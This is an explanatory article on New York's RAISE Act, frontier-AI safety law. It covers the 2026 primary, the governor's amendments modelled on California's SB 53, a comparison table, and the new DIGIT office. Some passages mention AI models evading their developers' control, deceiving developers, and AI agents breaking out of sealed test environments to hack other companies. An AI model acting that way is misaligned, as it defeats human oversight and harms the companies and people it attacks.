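Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 with 35% of the vote, to 39% for Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the Assembly. Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, endorsed Lasher, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million. The race was close enough that the attacks on Bores may have affected the result, but so may Lasher's endorsements or Bloomberg's money.

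Lasher had supported the RAISE Act, so Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation. "We win either way," Carson had said before the vote. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending was partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". The signal was mixed, because leading on AI regulation could attract millions of dollars in attacks and even more in support. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost in the November general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

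## What did the governor change, and what does the law require?

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after the sponsors agreed to replace nearly all of its text with wording based on California's SB 53. In ten days of bargaining, they won back a short deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations and a new state office to supervise developers. They lost the ban on dangerous releases and most of the bill's coverage of companies with little revenue.

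### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 was the first law of its kind in the United States and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. A developer that has trained a frontier model and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety plan, follow it and review it every year. When it releases a model, it must also publish a report summarising its own risk tests, but the law does not stop it from releasing a model that fails them. Developers must report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*).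 The law also protects employees who report dangers.

### Ten days in December

The RAISE Act reached Hochul on 9 December, which gave her until 20 December to act. That same day she sent the legislature a marked-up copy. She had replaced the whole text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*.

Lapowsky (2025), who broke the story in Transformer, quoted two anonymous people who had read the markup and clearly disliked it. One saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it. SB 53 already bound the same companies, so a New York copy of it would mainly have let the state's attorney general punish them too. The sources also said Hochul had gone further than Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, which preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Tech:NYC declined to comment.

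One source guessed that the super PAC attacking Bores had "scared" Hochul, but this is unconfirmed. Hochul's spokesperson replied that donations do not affect government decisions.

On 11 December President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. But the order gave Hochul a reason to keep the RAISE Act close to California's SB 53, since some people were already proposing SB 53 as the model for a national standard.

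The next day more than 150 New York parents, some of whom had lost children to what they called the harms of chatbots and social media, asked Hochul to sign the bill "as passed". In their letter, which the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published, they called the bill's requirements "minimalist guardrails" and said it would keep a company from releasing a model that encouraged self-harm in minors. In almost any realistic case it would not have done so, because such harm fell far outside the bill's definition of critical harm. The parents also praised the bill for creating no new bureaucracy, but a new bureaucracy later became one of the sponsors' main gains.

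The talks stalled at first because Hochul treated her text as a best offer and the legislators would not accept it, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. They reached a deal in the final week, and Hochul signed the bill that Friday, one day before the deadline. In her approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* quotes her public statement that New York and California now had "a unified benchmark".

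### The chapter amendment

The changes still needed a second bill, a chapter amendment, numbered S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly. The Senate passed S8828 on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March as Chapter 96 of that year's laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

The June text was to take effect 90 days after the first signing. Counsel Stack's *§ 1424* (2026), a legal database's copy of one section, gives that date as 19 March. The amendment moved the starting date to 1 January 2027, but it came after 19 March, so the stricter June version seems to have been New York law for eight days.

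### The three texts compared

| | Bill as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 (California) | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of a frontier model that had spent over $100 million training such models | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Harm threshold | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
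| Deployment ban | Yes, if release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Safety plan | Published; had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | Published and followed; says how the developer "approaches" risks | Published and followed; says "in detail" how the developer "handles" risks |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours, including on reasonable belief | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, including on reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
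| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcing body | Attorney general | Attorney general; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The new office is probably the sponsors' most valuable gain. It can write regulations, and the act specifically lets it consider further reporting requirements, such as having companies send it their safety plans. California gave its own agency no general power to write regulations, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. The Department of Financial Services has almost a decade of experience regulating cybersecurity at banks and insurers.

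Large developers will pay for the office through fees. Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, they must also file a statement with the office that names their main owners and contacts, and they must renew it every two years. The act gives the office no power to refuse a company because its model is dangerous, so this is registration rather than licensing. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a filing, which is trivial for a business with $500 million in revenue.

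The change from "approaches" to "handles" makes a vague plan harder to defend. A company could describe its approach to biological risk by stating good intentions, but describing in detail how it handles the risk should require it to name tests, thresholds and safeguards. How much this matters will depend on what the office accepts.

The deployment ban was the biggest loss. Without it, a large developer can release a model it knows to be dangerous, as long as it discloses its test results, doesn't lie about them and follows its own plan. The plan therefore matters more than it did in June, and the law is clearer that the developer must follow it. The developer must now "comply with" the plan, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. But the developer writes the plan itself, and while the bill as passed set at least a loose standard for the plan's protections, the amended law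 mostly lists ten subjects the plan must cover. One of these is the use of outside experts to assess risks, but the law doesn't require an audit.

The state attorney general also lost the power to ask for a nearly complete copy of a developer's safety plan, and developers no longer have to keep detailed records of their tests. Large developers must instead send the new office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. California has a similar rule. These summaries are useful because companies often use their most capable models themselves before anyone else can.

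The special rule on distilled models was also removed. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that removing it "let China off the hook", since it had been meant to catch companies like DeepSeek. The complaint is overstated because the rule did little to reach outsiders who distilled someone else's model.

The final text is broader than the June bill in a few places. It lowers the casualty threshold, and its definition of catastrophic risk now includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition also lists cyberattacks, one of the two dangers in the experts' letter, but still excludes those that a human hacker directs.

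### "Strongest in the country" or "watered down"?

Gounardes told City & State New York that the legislature had passed "the strongest law in the country". City & State New York called the rules "watered down" in the headline of the same article. The two descriptions are based on different comparisons, and both are largely right.

The law is much weaker than the bill the legislature passed. It has no deployment ban, its maximum fines are a tenth as large, and most of it doesn't apply to companies below the revenue threshold. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

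New York's law was stricter than California's SB 53 on most of the points where the two differed. The sponsors' list of gains, in New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), is accurate about the deadline, the office and the fines. But it omits that SB 53 protects whistleblowers and New York's law does not, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* noted. An article in the New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that the act did not go substantively further than SB 53. That is fair to the safety duties, which are nearly the same in both laws, but it gives too little weight to New York's regulator, which can add to them.

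Calling the law the "strongest" was therefore defensible in December 2025, when only one other state had a frontier AI law. Illinois has since enacted one, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The companies most affected did not seem worried. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the combination of the two states' laws "a big step in the right direction". Tech:NYC (2025), which had criticised the bill in June, welcomed its alignment with California's law, SB 53. The New York law added few requirements for companies that already had to comply with SB 53.

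### A laboratory with $150 million in training costs and no revenue

Suppose an independent laboratory has spent $150 million on the final training run of one very large model and has not yet sold anything.

The bill as passed would have fully covered the laboratory. It would have needed a published safety plan, records of its tests and a yearly review, and it could not have deployed the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A first violation could have cost it $10 million. If the laboratory had instead spent the $150 million training three separate $50 million models from scratch, it would have had no duties under the bill.

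The model's cost doesn't matter under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act. If the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, the laboratory is a "frontier developer", but it lacks the revenue to be a "large" one, so it needs no safety plan and does not have to register. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report covering details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. It may not make misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

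The act does little to enforce those duties. The penalty section of New York State Senate bill A9449 mentions only large developers, so the act provides no fine for a laboratory that has no revenue and hides an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine, however, lists New York's penalties among the rules for all frontier developers.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a model's abilities don't depend on whether anyone has paid for it. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a technology giant's research subsidiary can't avoid the heavier duties by earning nothing. An independent company like Safe Superintelligence could avoid them if it trains models large enough for the law to cover but has little revenue. However, dropping the cost test means the lighter duties will reach more developers as computing gets cheaper.

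### Stolen model weights, with nobody yet hurt

Suppose hackers copy the weights of a large developer's best model, and there is no sign yet of what they plan to do with it.

Under the bill as passed, a developer would have had 72 hours to report the theft of a model to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would very likely have met that test. If the model was less capable, the developer could have argued that the theft didn't meet it.

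Neither SB 53 nor the law as amended requires a developer to report a theft of model weights unless it "results in death or bodily injury", because otherwise the theft isn't a critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover other thefts. A developer must still report a theft if the model helped it by deceiving the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the thieves later hurt someone, the 72 hours for reporting start when the developer knows this or has good reason to believe it.

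The sponsors' best-known gain is therefore smaller than it appears, because New York got its deadline back for a narrower set of events. A warning about stolen weights is most useful before anyone has used them, when police can look for the thieves and other companies can check their own defences. The law still requires a large developer to describe in its safety plan how it protects unreleased weights, and the attorney general could seek a fine if poor security violated that plan. The new office might also be able to require companies to report thefts, though a company could argue that such a rule contradicts the definition the legislature chose.

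### Getting ready for January 2027

The new office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On 21 September 2026, about three months before enforcement was due to begin, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Hochul said the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch", which the RAISE Act has never required.

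The announcement followed several cases in which AI agents had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. The law would require a report of such an event only if someone was physically hurt, the damage reached catastrophic levels, or the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The state's announcement did not name any company that the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The act requires DIGIT to publish a list of registered developers.

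The state also said that a research centre would test AI models independently, Shanklin (2026) reported the same day in *New York will independently test AI models*. This could partly make up for the yearly audit that legislators cut from the bill. But the RAISE Act doesn't require companies to hand over models for testing, so the centre may have to rely on their cooperation or on models that are already public.

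On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In September her office had publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development, though the portal does not fill the gap in the act's legal protections for whistleblowers.

The public will learn little from the incident reports themselves, because the law exempts them, along with the summaries on internal use, from New York's Freedom of Information Law. The bill as passed had no such clause, although the state's general exceptions for trade secrets and security would have kept some reports private. The sponsors said that the final law "expands access" to incident reports, but they can only have meant access for other government agencies, since DIGIT may forward the reports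 to them. Members of the public can report an incident to DIGIT, and from 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised totals. Because the law covers only a few companies, even those totals may have to be vague to stay anonymous.

### The threat of a federal challenge

Bores said at the signing that the sponsors had defeated Trump's attempt to stop the act. This claim was premature, because the executive order works through later lawsuits and funding decisions. In April 2026 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the New York and California laws "could be prime targets". Another firm, Wiley, saw New York's departures from SB 53 as a problem in themselves. Its *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) described the act as "another unique state standard", in tension with the administration's wish for a single national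 one. Each improvement the sponsors won over California's text slightly strengthened the federal government's argument against a patchwork of state laws.

The administration still opposed restrictive state AI laws in September, when a White House official told Spangler that the "most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Trump has also asked Congress to override state laws on AI development, which would be more secure than suing each state.

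If the federal government adopts reporting standards at least as strict as New York's, DIGIT can let developers follow those instead, as long as they send the state copies of their reports.
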